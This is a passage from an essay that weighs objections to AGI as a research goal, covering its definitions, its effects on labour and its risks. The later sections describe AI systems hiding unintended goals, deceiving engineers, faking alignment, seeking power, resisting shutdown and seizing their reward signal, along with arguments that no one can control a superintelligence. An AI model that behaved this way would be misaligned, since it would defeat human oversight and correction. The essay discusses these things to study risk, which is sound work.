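A specific aim also gives a laboratory's director more reason to refuse projects. If an engineer asks for a third of the budget to improve the model's performance in mathematical olympiads, the director of a cancer diagnosis laboratory can refuse unless the engineer explains how it would help patients. The director of an AGI laboratory has little reason to refuse, because mathematics is part of general intelligence. She would have as little reason to refuse a project on music or office politics.

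A specific aim can still be a bad one. If the aim were to miss no cancers, a program could meet it by reporting cancer on every scan. Suppose a hospital scans 100,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 have cancer. Its doctors now miss 80 cases and give false alarms to 10% of the healthy people, or 9,900. A new system misses 40 cases but gives false alarms to 20%, or 19,800. That is about 250 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile is a question of values. A specific aim doesn't avoid such questions, but it makes them hard to overlook.

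A laboratory working on cancer diagnosis can compare very different proposals, such as a checklist for doctors and a large neural network, by how many cancers each would find for the same money. An AGI laboratory choosing between better reasoning and better memory must first decide how much each is worth.

A general system can, however, find more cases than a specialised one even if it improves the diagnosis of each disease less. Suppose it reduces missed diagnoses only from 8% to 6%, but does so for fifty diseases with 1,000 cases each. It would find 1,000 more cases a year, while the specialised system would find 40 more. A laboratory that cared about only one cancer might never have built the general system. Even here, the number of missed diagnoses shows that the general system is better, and its score as an AGI adds no further evidence.

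### Whether there will be an AGI moment

Many people also expect AGI to be a milestone, an event that will show companies and governments that it's time to act. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it won't be. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and its effects on the war and world politics were immediate. They expect that AGI's arrival won't be obvious and that its effects won't be immediate.

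Critics say it won't be obvious when AGI has been achieved, because every kind of definition has a flaw. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, depend on the world as much as on the machine. However capable an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers if people rightly refuse to let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply, because machines keep passing behavioural tests without having the human-like qualities the tests were meant to reveal. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that do well on benchmarks and not much else.

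The effects of AGI won't be immediate because businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganise themselves before they can benefit from a new technology, and governments have to adapt their laws. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an announcement of AGI wouldn't change what a business or a ministry should do.

Something can be a research milestone even if its effects are slow. The transistor, invented in 1947, took decades to transform the economy, but engineers still have good reason to regard it as a turning point. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they say people can only identify AGI meaningfully in retrospect. Their argument is therefore stronger against planning around the arrival of AGI than against doing research towards it.

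They also admit that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, which might speed up AI research without limit and have some sudden effects. They want early warning systems for this but point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because a machine could be very good at AI research and still fall well short of AGI. This is a reason to watch for that ability in particular, and it matters more now that OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine how fast the field advances within a few years.

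AGI once had practical consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, because their contract tied some of Microsoft's rights to its arrival. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies dropped this clause in April 2026 and agreed that Microsoft would have a licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer an independent panel to declare AGI. A date is easier to check than the arrival of AGI, but the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon, so the change is only weak evidence about the concept. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which compares definitions, also treats AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that the "winning" company can declare.

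Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, raised another difficulty at a summit in India in February 2026. Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* quotes him as saying that the idea of AGI reaching human levels is now "meaningless", because AI will be extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. Suppose a system becomes expert at breaking into computers this year but takes another ten years to develop a reliable memory. If AGI requires both, it would arrive ten years after the danger did. Bengio wants scientists to evaluate particular capabilities and risks instead. His objection depends on abilities remaining uneven. It shows that AGI would be a poor warning of danger, but a laboratory could still aim to even out those abilities.

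### General methods and general goals

The history in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is a problem for anyone who prefers specific goals. Sutton argues that general methods that use more and more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

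Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A piece of chess knowledge that improves a program as much as doubling its computing power therefore gives its inventor a lead of only two years. The added knowledge may also complicate the program and make it harder to take advantage of cheaper computing.

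This is a strong argument for general methods, but a general method needn't produce a general system. Search is useful for many problems, but Deep Blue, which relied on it, could only play chess. All of Sutton's examples also had narrow goals, such as winning a game or transcribing speech, and those goals let everyone see that the general methods were better. The laboratory that wants to halve missed diagnoses could follow Sutton's advice completely by training a general learning algorithm on as many scans as it can get.

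But his history also shows a weakness in short-term goals. He says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term and is satisfying, but that progress later levels off. If the laboratory has to show fewer missed diagnoses by next year, it will be tempted to build in human knowledge. A distant goal gives researchers a reason to persist with a method that is behind for now, as neural networks were for decades.

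Other distant goals besides AGI could also reward general methods. A laboratory might aim to halve missed diagnoses of every disease within twenty years. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for adaptability, which they measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn.

Defenders of AGI can add that people pursuing general intelligence have produced many useful things. Even Hayes and Ford say that many creative pioneers of computer science shared Turing's dream, and that one of the first compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a computer, was presented at a meeting on intelligent machines. More recently, companies that aim at AGI have built models that find security flaws and write software. The goal clearly hasn't prevented good work, but it is harder to say how much of that work it caused, because nobody knows what the same people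 would have done with the same money and a different aim.

### Whether the goal or the hype causes the traps

Some of the traps would be much less of a problem if companies stopped exaggerating. Speakers could do much to dispel the illusion of consensus by saying in a sentence which definition of AGI they mean. Researchers could avoid much of the bad science by naming their tests in advance, whether or not they were aiming at AGI.

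Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the problems in the paper's section on bad science all exist independently of AGI, though the vagueness of the term makes them much worse. In their conference slides, he and his colleagues say that the pursuit of AGI "catalyzes known issues". He had also been surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were.

Their examples are better evidence that the issues exist than that AGI catalyses them. Expert systems, benchmark-chasing and faulty image recognition would all have happened even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI. A fairer test would compare experiments that researchers present as steps towards AGI with similar experiments that they don't, and see which more often state a hypothesis in advance and which hold up better when others repeat them. If there were no difference, the claim about bad science would lose much of its support. Blili-Hamelin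 and colleagues don't propose such a test, but this is typical of position papers. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) examined 191 of them, a sample that included this one, and found that only 1 explicitly said what would count against its position.

Generality debt depends much less on hype. A completely honest laboratory that aims at general ability still hasn't said what the ability is for, and its testers don't know under what conditions the system has to work. It can fix this by committing to particular uses and testing for them before release, much as a drug company has to say which disease a new drug treats. The laboratory could then use AGI to guide its long-term research and judge its products against specific goals.

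That arrangement would suit a single laboratory better than a whole field. If every funder and university chose projects for their contribution to AGI, other promising work would be hard to fund, however modestly everyone described the goal. Mitchell once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the aim was to help people and AGI played no part. An engineer there who enabled someone to speak again would have fully achieved her aim, but her work would hardly count in a field that measured progress by generality.

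## Whether machines that match people in everything are worth wanting

Some critics don't think people should want machines that can do everything people can, even if the machines work and do whatever their owners tell them to do. This objection is separate from the claim that AGI is a poor guide for research, because AGI might be a poor guide and still be a fine thing to have.

### Tasks that machines should not have

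The best-known version of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in the program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he counted therapy and judging court cases among the tasks that people should keep from computers, no matter how capable computers become. He was also appalled by the idea of connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and he objected to research on speech recognition, partly because he expected governments to use it for surveillance.

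Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that deciding is a kind of computation, which somebody could eventually program, while choosing takes judgement, which draws on emotions and other things that nobody can put into numbers. Suppose sentencing guidelines give three years in prison to a burglar with two earlier convictions. A judge who works out that sentence is deciding, but she is choosing when she asks whether to show the burglar mercy because he broke in to steal food.

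He thought that people who only calculate can do harm with good intentions. The University of St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* retell his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought it wasn't enough to call the bombing wrong, so they proposed an alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) sets no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thinks its intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns, because a computer doesn't grow up as a person does. This suggests that greater intelligence alone would not produce a machine that matched people in everything, including judgement.

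John McCarthy, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth workshop, had written a hostile review of the book. He accused Weizenbaum of using computers to support the view that science is morally wrong, and of making extreme statements that he later contradicted. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, was kinder, and thought that even readers who weren't alarmed could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answers the point about alien intelligence with the example of deaf and blind people, who learn about the world very differently from others yet come to see it in a surprisingly similar way. But these people still have human bodies and families, which weakens the example.

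Weizenbaum would have objected even to a computer therapist that understood people perfectly, because he also worried about how its patients would come to see themselves. A surgeon has to treat a patient as an object while cutting, he wrote, but nobody should encourage patients to see themselves that way, and he feared that a mechanical therapist would. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders while harming the patient. McCarthy replied that a treatment that destroys essential parts of someone's personality isn't a cure. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature, but not immoral if researchers tested the program for benefits and side effects, as they would any other treatment.

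Such tests would detect some of what Weizenbaum feared. Researchers could ask patients how they saw themselves after six months with the machine. But he also expected damage to human culture as a whole, which a trial can't easily measure because patients treated by a machine and patients treated by a person live in the same culture.

McCarthy also asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding research that Weizenbaum would call obscene. The question was fair, because Weizenbaum had given examples but no general rule. One possible rule is to keep a task for people when those it serves need another person's respect or understanding as well as a good result. Someone with a broken leg mostly wants it to heal, but someone on trial may also want a judge who can imagine going to prison. However, this rule is about how people use machines, so a country could have AGI, use it to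 design drugs and still keep human judges. Weizenbaum's objection counts against AGI as a goal only if the goal includes replacing people in such work, or if nobody could resist replacing them once the machines were available.

### Wages and bargaining power

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) expects human-like AI to create enormous wealth, but he worries that most people would have no way to insist on a share of it.

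The argument begins with the difference between augmentation, in which a machine helps people do things they couldn't do before, and automation, in which it does their work for them. Suppose an accountant using good software earns her firm $400 a day, and the software earns nothing without her. If she leaves, the firm loses $400 a day, so she can bargain for a good part of that sum. But if a machine can do her whole job for $50 a day, then however good she is, the firm has no reason to pay her more than that.

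Brynjolfsson then extends the point from wages to power. Most of the knowledge an economy needs has always been in people's heads, where nobody else can own it. People with such knowledge can ask for a voice in decisions as well as for money. Once the knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner can buy, copy and accumulate it. A government could tax the owners and pay everybody an income, but the recipients would have little power to object if the owners later changed the arrangement. He calls this the Turing Trap, because people without power would have no way to regain it. He cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed compensating the workers who lost from it, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain.

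He adds that automation is the less valuable of the two uses. If the legendary inventor Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago to do all the work of his fellow Greeks, including herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and bleeding the sick, they would have had leisure and plenty of pots. But their health and living standards would have been far below ours. Most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that no ancient king could have had. Producing them also takes new kinds of work, and 60% of people now have occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

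Even if augmentation is worth more, Brynjolfsson finds excessive incentives for automation among researchers, managers and governments. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the task is possible, which makes it a safe project for a graduate student. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to reorganise a business, and wages are the largest cost in almost every company's budget. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, so a company that made a billion dollars in profit with no employees would generate much less tax than one that made the same profit with a thousand.

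The Daedalus example is a good argument against machines that can only repeat what people already do, but AGI would do more than that. Machines that matched the Greeks in everything would also have matched their curiosity, and might eventually have discovered that bleeding the sick does harm. Brynjolfsson himself says that AGI, taken literally, isn't human-like, because it would combine every kind of intelligence.

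But this makes his worry about bargaining more serious. New occupations have helped workers because machines couldn't do the new jobs. He and his colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A program might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but it couldn't do the job's other 26 tasks, such as comforting a patient. AGI would do all the cognitive tasks, so a new industry might not need to hire anybody. People could still find work if there weren't enough machines to do it all, but few employers would pay them more than it cost to run a machine.

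### Human parity as a mistaken vision

Brynjolfsson wants to correct the incentives rather than slow technology down. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, object to the vision behind the technology. They find that the stated missions of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory all aim to rival people and to build machines that work autonomously. They argue that these two aims lead in practice to centralisation, because a system seems more autonomous the fewer people it needs. Their example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. This part of their objection is about who makes the decisions, and it would also apply to other technologies that a few people controlled.

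Critics give several reasons for thinking human parity is a poor target. Technology can be useful without imitating a human ability, as videoconferencing has been for people who work together. Trying to outperform people at "economically valuable work" also takes today's economy as given, although what the economy values keeps changing, and nobody could earn a living as a programmer before there were computers.

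Siddarth and colleagues suggest that human level is the worst level to aim for. A machine far below it replaces nobody, and improving one far above it replaces nobody further, so most of the harm to workers comes as a machine approaches human performance. But a machine far above human level stops displacing workers only because it has already displaced them.

They argue against autonomy on the grounds that intelligence is social. They cite research on cultural evolution which found that early humans improved their stone tools very slowly when they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering things together. This gives reason to doubt that a machine working alone would achieve much, but it doesn't rule out a machine that can do whatever a person can and also works well with others. The objection applies more to OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems" than to AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues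 define it.

Siddarth and colleagues see a better model in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the predictions help medical researchers with work that people do well. The example is awkward for their argument because Demis Hassabis said DeepMind aimed to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They note that DeepMind often avoided focusing single-mindedly on comparisons with humans, but AlphaFold still shows that a laboratory can build an excellent tool for human experts while pursuing general intelligence. They also decline to oppose AGI itself, because many of them consider it too poorly defined to oppose and they don't want to lend it meaning by doing so.

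### The evidence on jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of displacement in payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found none across the economy as a whole. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had risen by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among more experienced workers.

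The pattern resembles the one Brynjolfsson predicted in 2022. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the findings, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it more to complement workers. Firms seem to have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

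Economists at Google blamed interest rates instead, according to Fortune. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, according to the Stanford institute SIEPR.

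Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. The think tank Brookings describes research on AI and the labour market as still at a very early stage.

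All these figures concern language models used by today's employers, so they can't show what AGI would do. The absence of widespread displacement is weak reassurance, because current systems still need people for much of their work. The gap among young workers is only a hint of what might happen with systems that don't need people. A more useful finding is that young people lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. If tacit knowledge protects experienced workers, AGI would remove much of that protection by matching the cognitive part of what they know. Even before then, firms that stop hiring beginners could run short of experienced staff.

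### Human worth and human performance

Some critics would object even if nobody lost income. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that defining intelligence as the performance of tasks diminishes what people value in themselves. In her view, calling a machine superhuman because it performs tasks better leaves out much of what it is to be human, such as caring about how things turn out.

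Two Vatican offices take a similar view on religious grounds in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence. They regard intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth. In their view, human dignity comes from God and doesn't depend on skill or success, so they warn against valuing people for the work they can do. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV named AI as a new challenge to human dignity, justice and labour.

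If people's worth doesn't depend on what they can do, a machine that does more can't reduce it. A child who comes last in a race matters no less for losing, even to a machine. Vallor and the Vatican therefore give better reasons to reject a way of describing people than to reject AGI. They could reply that people will believe the description anyway. A company whose mission is to build machines that outperform humans at most economically valuable work may teach its customers to judge each other by the same standard, which is close to what Weizenbaum feared from automated therapy. Nobody has tested that prediction, and employers were judging people by their output long before anyone spoke of AGI.

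Rowson (2026) argues instead, in *AGI*, that intelligence is not what humanity lacks. He allows that open-ended reasoning might help with incurable diseases and difficult diagnoses, but he finds it unclear which other major problems come from a lack of general intelligence rather than from greed, warmongering, perverse incentives or delusion. He expects more intelligence to amplify these faults.

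Rowson is right that a clever machine won't make its owner kinder. An AGI that obeyed a warmonger would make war more efficiently. But inventions can reduce the harm that people's faults do without curing the faults. A greedy power company burns coal while coal is the cheapest fuel, and the same greed will make it switch if somebody invents a cheaper clean one. Much suffering also does come from a shortage of intelligence, even if wars have other causes, because many people die of diseases that no doctor understands.

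### Life without necessary work

Defenders of AGI can start by pointing out that necessity takes up much of people's lives. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years spends 80,000 hours at work, and many people spend those hours in jobs they would leave at once if they could afford to. Illness and poverty take up more of people's lives. If AGI could relieve people of much of this, a critic would need a strong reason to reject it.

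John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, welcomes the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them and are getting worse. He is less happy about automation elsewhere, because if machines make the discoveries and solve the moral and political problems, people lose the link between their efforts and what happens in the world. People could merge with machines to keep up, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits they value for their own sake.

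Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem, so people don't need jobs or most of their hobbies. Exercise is pointless if a pill keeps everyone fit, and so is studying if a machine can put knowledge into a person's brain. Bostrom thinks life could still be good. People could enjoy themselves more deeply than anyone does now and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes wouldn't have to be invented, because they depend on other people. For example, a dying man might ask his daughter to finish the garden he began, and a machine couldn't fulfil that request for her.

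Work can give people something that games don't, which is the knowledge that others need them. A nurse, for example, knows that her patients would be worse off without her. For people who most want to be needed, AGI could be a real loss, but it would be hard to justify protecting them from it if that left others worse off. A scientist who has spent thirty years looking for a cure may grieve if a machine finds it first, but it would be wrong to keep the cure from her patients until she had found it herself.

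People can also keep doing things that machines do better. They went on playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and parents would go on reading to their children even if a machine read better. This reply works well for activities that people can keep up on their own. It is weaker for a weaver, who may go on weaving but can't make a living once machines produce the same cloth for a tenth of the price. It is weakest for people who depend on someone else's choice, such as a patient who wants a human therapist when the clinic has replaced them all. A patient who could never afford a therapist, though, loses nothing if the clinic offers a machine that helps, unless Weizenbaum was right about what the machine would do to her view of herself.

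### If everyone owned a share

If every citizen owned an equal share in the machines and couldn't sell it, nobody would be poor because a machine took her job, since part of the machine's earnings would be hers. Much of the economic argument against AGI would then disappear, because that part objects to how the gains are distributed rather than to AGI itself. Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, makes a similar argument about present systems. He argues that their harms aren't inherent in the technology but come from using and developing it to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens. He favors regulation and policies that redirect research, because he doubts that more competition would be enough.

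Equal shares may be hard to get. Siddarth and colleagues don't find companies' promises of later redistribution credible while those companies do so little to spread power now. They add that when governments give people money, the few firms that dominate a market can raise their prices and take back part of it. These are strong reasons to settle ownership before AGI arrives, but they would be much weaker objections to AGI itself if someone did settle it.

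Equal shares would not fully answer Brynjolfsson, because his trap is about power as well as income. Strikes give workers power because others need their work. A government that could run its hospitals, power stations and army without its citizens would have little to fear from a strike, and could take their shares away. The example of pensioners suggests that this isn't inevitable. They can't strike, but in many countries they keep their incomes because they vote and the courts protect their property. However, they also live among workers who want pensions kept safe for their own old age, and with AGI there would be no such workers.

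This objection is to AGI itself, since it would apply to any machines that could do all of people's work, however fairly their owners shared the proceeds. It doesn't prove that people shouldn't want such machines, because laws and constitutions might protect people whose labour nobody needed, though no country has yet had to test this. Weizenbaum's objection would also apply even if the proceeds were shared equally, but a law requiring judges and therapists to be human would address much of it, and a country could pass one with or without AGI.

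## Whether AGI is too dangerous to aim at

Some critics fear that an AGI that always obeyed its owners might still leave everyone else powerless. Others fear that it wouldn't obey anyone and that the result could be a catastrophe, but they disagree about the cause. Some of them blame current training methods, which is a reason to wait for better ones. Others blame superhuman intelligence or autonomy itself, which may be a reason to give up the goal.

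### Superintelligence built with present techniques

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's techniques and knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers what goals the system has acquired. They expect that training for success at hard tasks will produce systems that pursue goals tenaciously, but not necessarily the goals their makers intended. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would take the resources people need to live, and that people would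 be too weak to stop it. Engineers would get only one attempt, because they can't find out whether their precautions hold against a superintelligence until they have built one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a system can acquire the wrong goal. Engineers may reward the wrong thing. A cleaning robot rewarded for each bag of dust it fills, for example, may learn to empty the bags onto the carpet and refill them. Or engineers may reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. If everything on the floor was rubbish during training, the robot may have learned to remove everything from the floor, and nobody would notice until it tried to remove something that wasn't rubbish, such as a sleeping cat.

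A common reply is that AI systems improve gradually, so engineers can find and correct faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. This approach works only if strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones. A system that expected engineers to correct it would have a reason to hide its goals, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived people or pretended to share their aims. But those experiments also support the reply, since researchers found the deception while the models were still too weak to do much harm.

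The argument also needs a reason to think that a system with unintended goals would try to take power. The usual one is instrumental convergence, the idea that power, resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend it against the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power needn't serve a goal better than moderate power, and that seeking it has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system much stronger than humanity, and that extreme power would help with open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure everywhere and for ever, even if it wouldn't help with limited ones, such as having fun tonight.

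Other critics expect an AGI to act from habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than to maximise anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that it would still have to plan to do difficult work, and that anything able to plan could see that power is useful. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Engineers could reduce the danger by giving machines modest goals, such as booking one flight, but only if they could ensure that the machines had no other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone now knows how to do this. If researchers learned how, the condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction would no longer hold, so their objection is mainly to the method and the timing.

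### The claim that no method could control it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people could never control a superintelligence, no matter how long they waited or how they built it. To predict everything a cleverer agent will do, they would have to be as clever as the agent. An explanation simple enough for them to follow would leave out much of what determined its decision. They also could not fully verify a system that keeps learning and changing itself. If he is right, the objection applies to every method, so it is an objection to the goal.

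In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches almost the same conclusion. He imagines a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times as fast as she does, so they finish twenty weeks' work by the end of her first day. He also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways of varying. For example, a system might face 12 possible disturbances while its controller has only 3 responses. If no response has the same result for two different disturbances, the controller can't reduce the possible results to fewer than 4.

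The law doesn't imply that any of those four results is bad. People can control what matters to them without controlling everything. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, since anyone who could would be able to beat them, but as Aguirre himself points out, everybody can predict that they will only play chess. Similarly, it is a theorem that no procedure can check every possible program for interesting properties of its behaviour, yet engineers can write a particular program together with a proof that it stays within certain limits. But they don't know how to state "do no serious harm" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A superintelligence is also by definition not narrow, so it lacks the property that makes a chess program easy to confine.

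Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches" a mathematical fact. He notes that experts have examined the formal results less thoroughly than they would in pure mathematics, and he hopes that someone using totally different methods might build a general intelligence with provable safety properties. So on his view, the objection might not apply to one built with different methods.

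Yampolskiy's argument also applies to AGI only if AGI leads to superintelligence. Aguirre expects it would, because companies would compete to improve it and an AGI could improve itself. He admits that this is "not a law of nature", and that people might stop the process if a few of them controlled AGI and felt no pressure to race. A country that was sure it could stop AI development at the level of a well-educated adult would have little reason to accept the argument as a case against AGI.

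### Autonomy, generality and intelligence in one machine

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the greatest danger comes from a machine that has a high degree of all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but leaves people to act on the answers. He defines "full" AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive work, without supervision, at least as well as the top experts. No human can do that, so his definition requires far more capability than Hendrycks and colleagues' does. He wants developers of such a system to pay for any harm it causes even if they weren't at fault, and would apply ordinary liability when one of the three properties is absent or safely limited.

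He thinks many of the risks, including war, would remain even if the machine did what its owners wanted. He sees four ways for a race to AGI to end: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, one side would have to disable rivals that may have nuclear weapons, and those rivals would have a reason to attack first. If several sides arrived together, they would have moved too fast to keep control. He concludes that only stopping the race ends well. But governments would take such risks only if they believed a lead in AGI would be decisive. If its effects take decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government would have little reason to start a war because it had fallen a year behind.

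Another risk is that people hand over control voluntarily. A chief executive whose competitors use AGI advisers has to use one too. Its advice is consistently good, and eventually she does little except approve it. Each decision to rely on the adviser may be sensible, which is why better alignment wouldn't prevent this loss of control.

Alignment can increase the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned AGI might take over, while an aligned one would give its owners the power to do so. They don't think this tradeoff is inescapable, because some ways of aligning a machine needn't make it easier to misuse, but they think many current techniques plausibly do. Good government would reduce this danger, so the objection is partly to who would own AGI.

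Aguirre heads his conclusion "we must not build AGI", but he accepts that building it might go well under certain conditions. People would have to build it carefully, keep it under control, use it for humanity's benefit and prevent it from developing into an uncontrollable superintelligence. Many of those affected would also have to agree on how to govern it. The website for his book, Keep the Future Human, says that such systems must not be built "until we can guarantee they are secure". He therefore objects to AGI under present conditions, which he expects to be hard to change.

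Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, agrees that nobody can fully control an AGI agent, even in principle. He would settle for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He says that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need autonomy, versatility and lifelong learning, because otherwise it would keep making bad choices or asking for instructions. If he is right, Aguirre's limits would rule out many useful machines. But he overstates what a useful machine needs, since restaurants already use robots that only carry plates.

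### The danger of agency

Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger more narrowly to agency, a system's ability to pursue goals in the world. Agency depends on how intelligent the system is, how strongly it is directed at goals, and what it is able to do. For example, a brilliant person with locked-in syndrome has little agency because they can't act on anything.

They argue that an agent can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would be safest if it didn't need people at all and they could no longer interfere with it. While it is weaker than they are, it does best to hide its intentions or make a deal, though the deal would probably last only until the agent could win a conflict. Training by reward adds a further risk. A worker who can alter his own time sheet can earn more by doing that than by working. Likewise, a machine that seeks the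 highest possible reward would do best to seize control of the reward and then protect its position.

This argument is partly about method, because Bengio and colleagues blame current training, which rewards systems for success or has them imitate people. But continued existence would help an agent achieve its goals however engineers had trained it. Whether this is an objection to AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", which are agents, but Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which Bengio helped write, doesn't require a system to pursue goals of its own. Bengio could therefore oppose AGI as OpenAI defines it and welcome AGI under the definition he helped write, provided the system only answered questions.

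Bengio and colleagues propose building an AI that explains the world without acting in it. The main reply is that such a system might not stay a non-agent. They concede that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program could do this automatically. The system would therefore still need security and laws to prevent misuse.

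### Testing a machine meant for every environment

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. They argue that a machine meant for every environment has no standard operating conditions comparable to a bridge's maximum load, so nobody can test whether it is safe to use. They conclude that people shouldn't build systems without a defined scope, whether or not those systems might try to take over.

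Companies do test general-purpose models before releasing them. They usually list particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or breaking into computers, and test how much a model can do in each area. They also hire people to attack the model's safeguards, and they release it in stages and watch how customers use it. Listing dangers partly makes up for the missing list of conditions, but it covers only dangers that someone has thought of. As Aguirre notes, GPT-4 developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Testers may also miss an ability that appears only when someone gives the model better tools.

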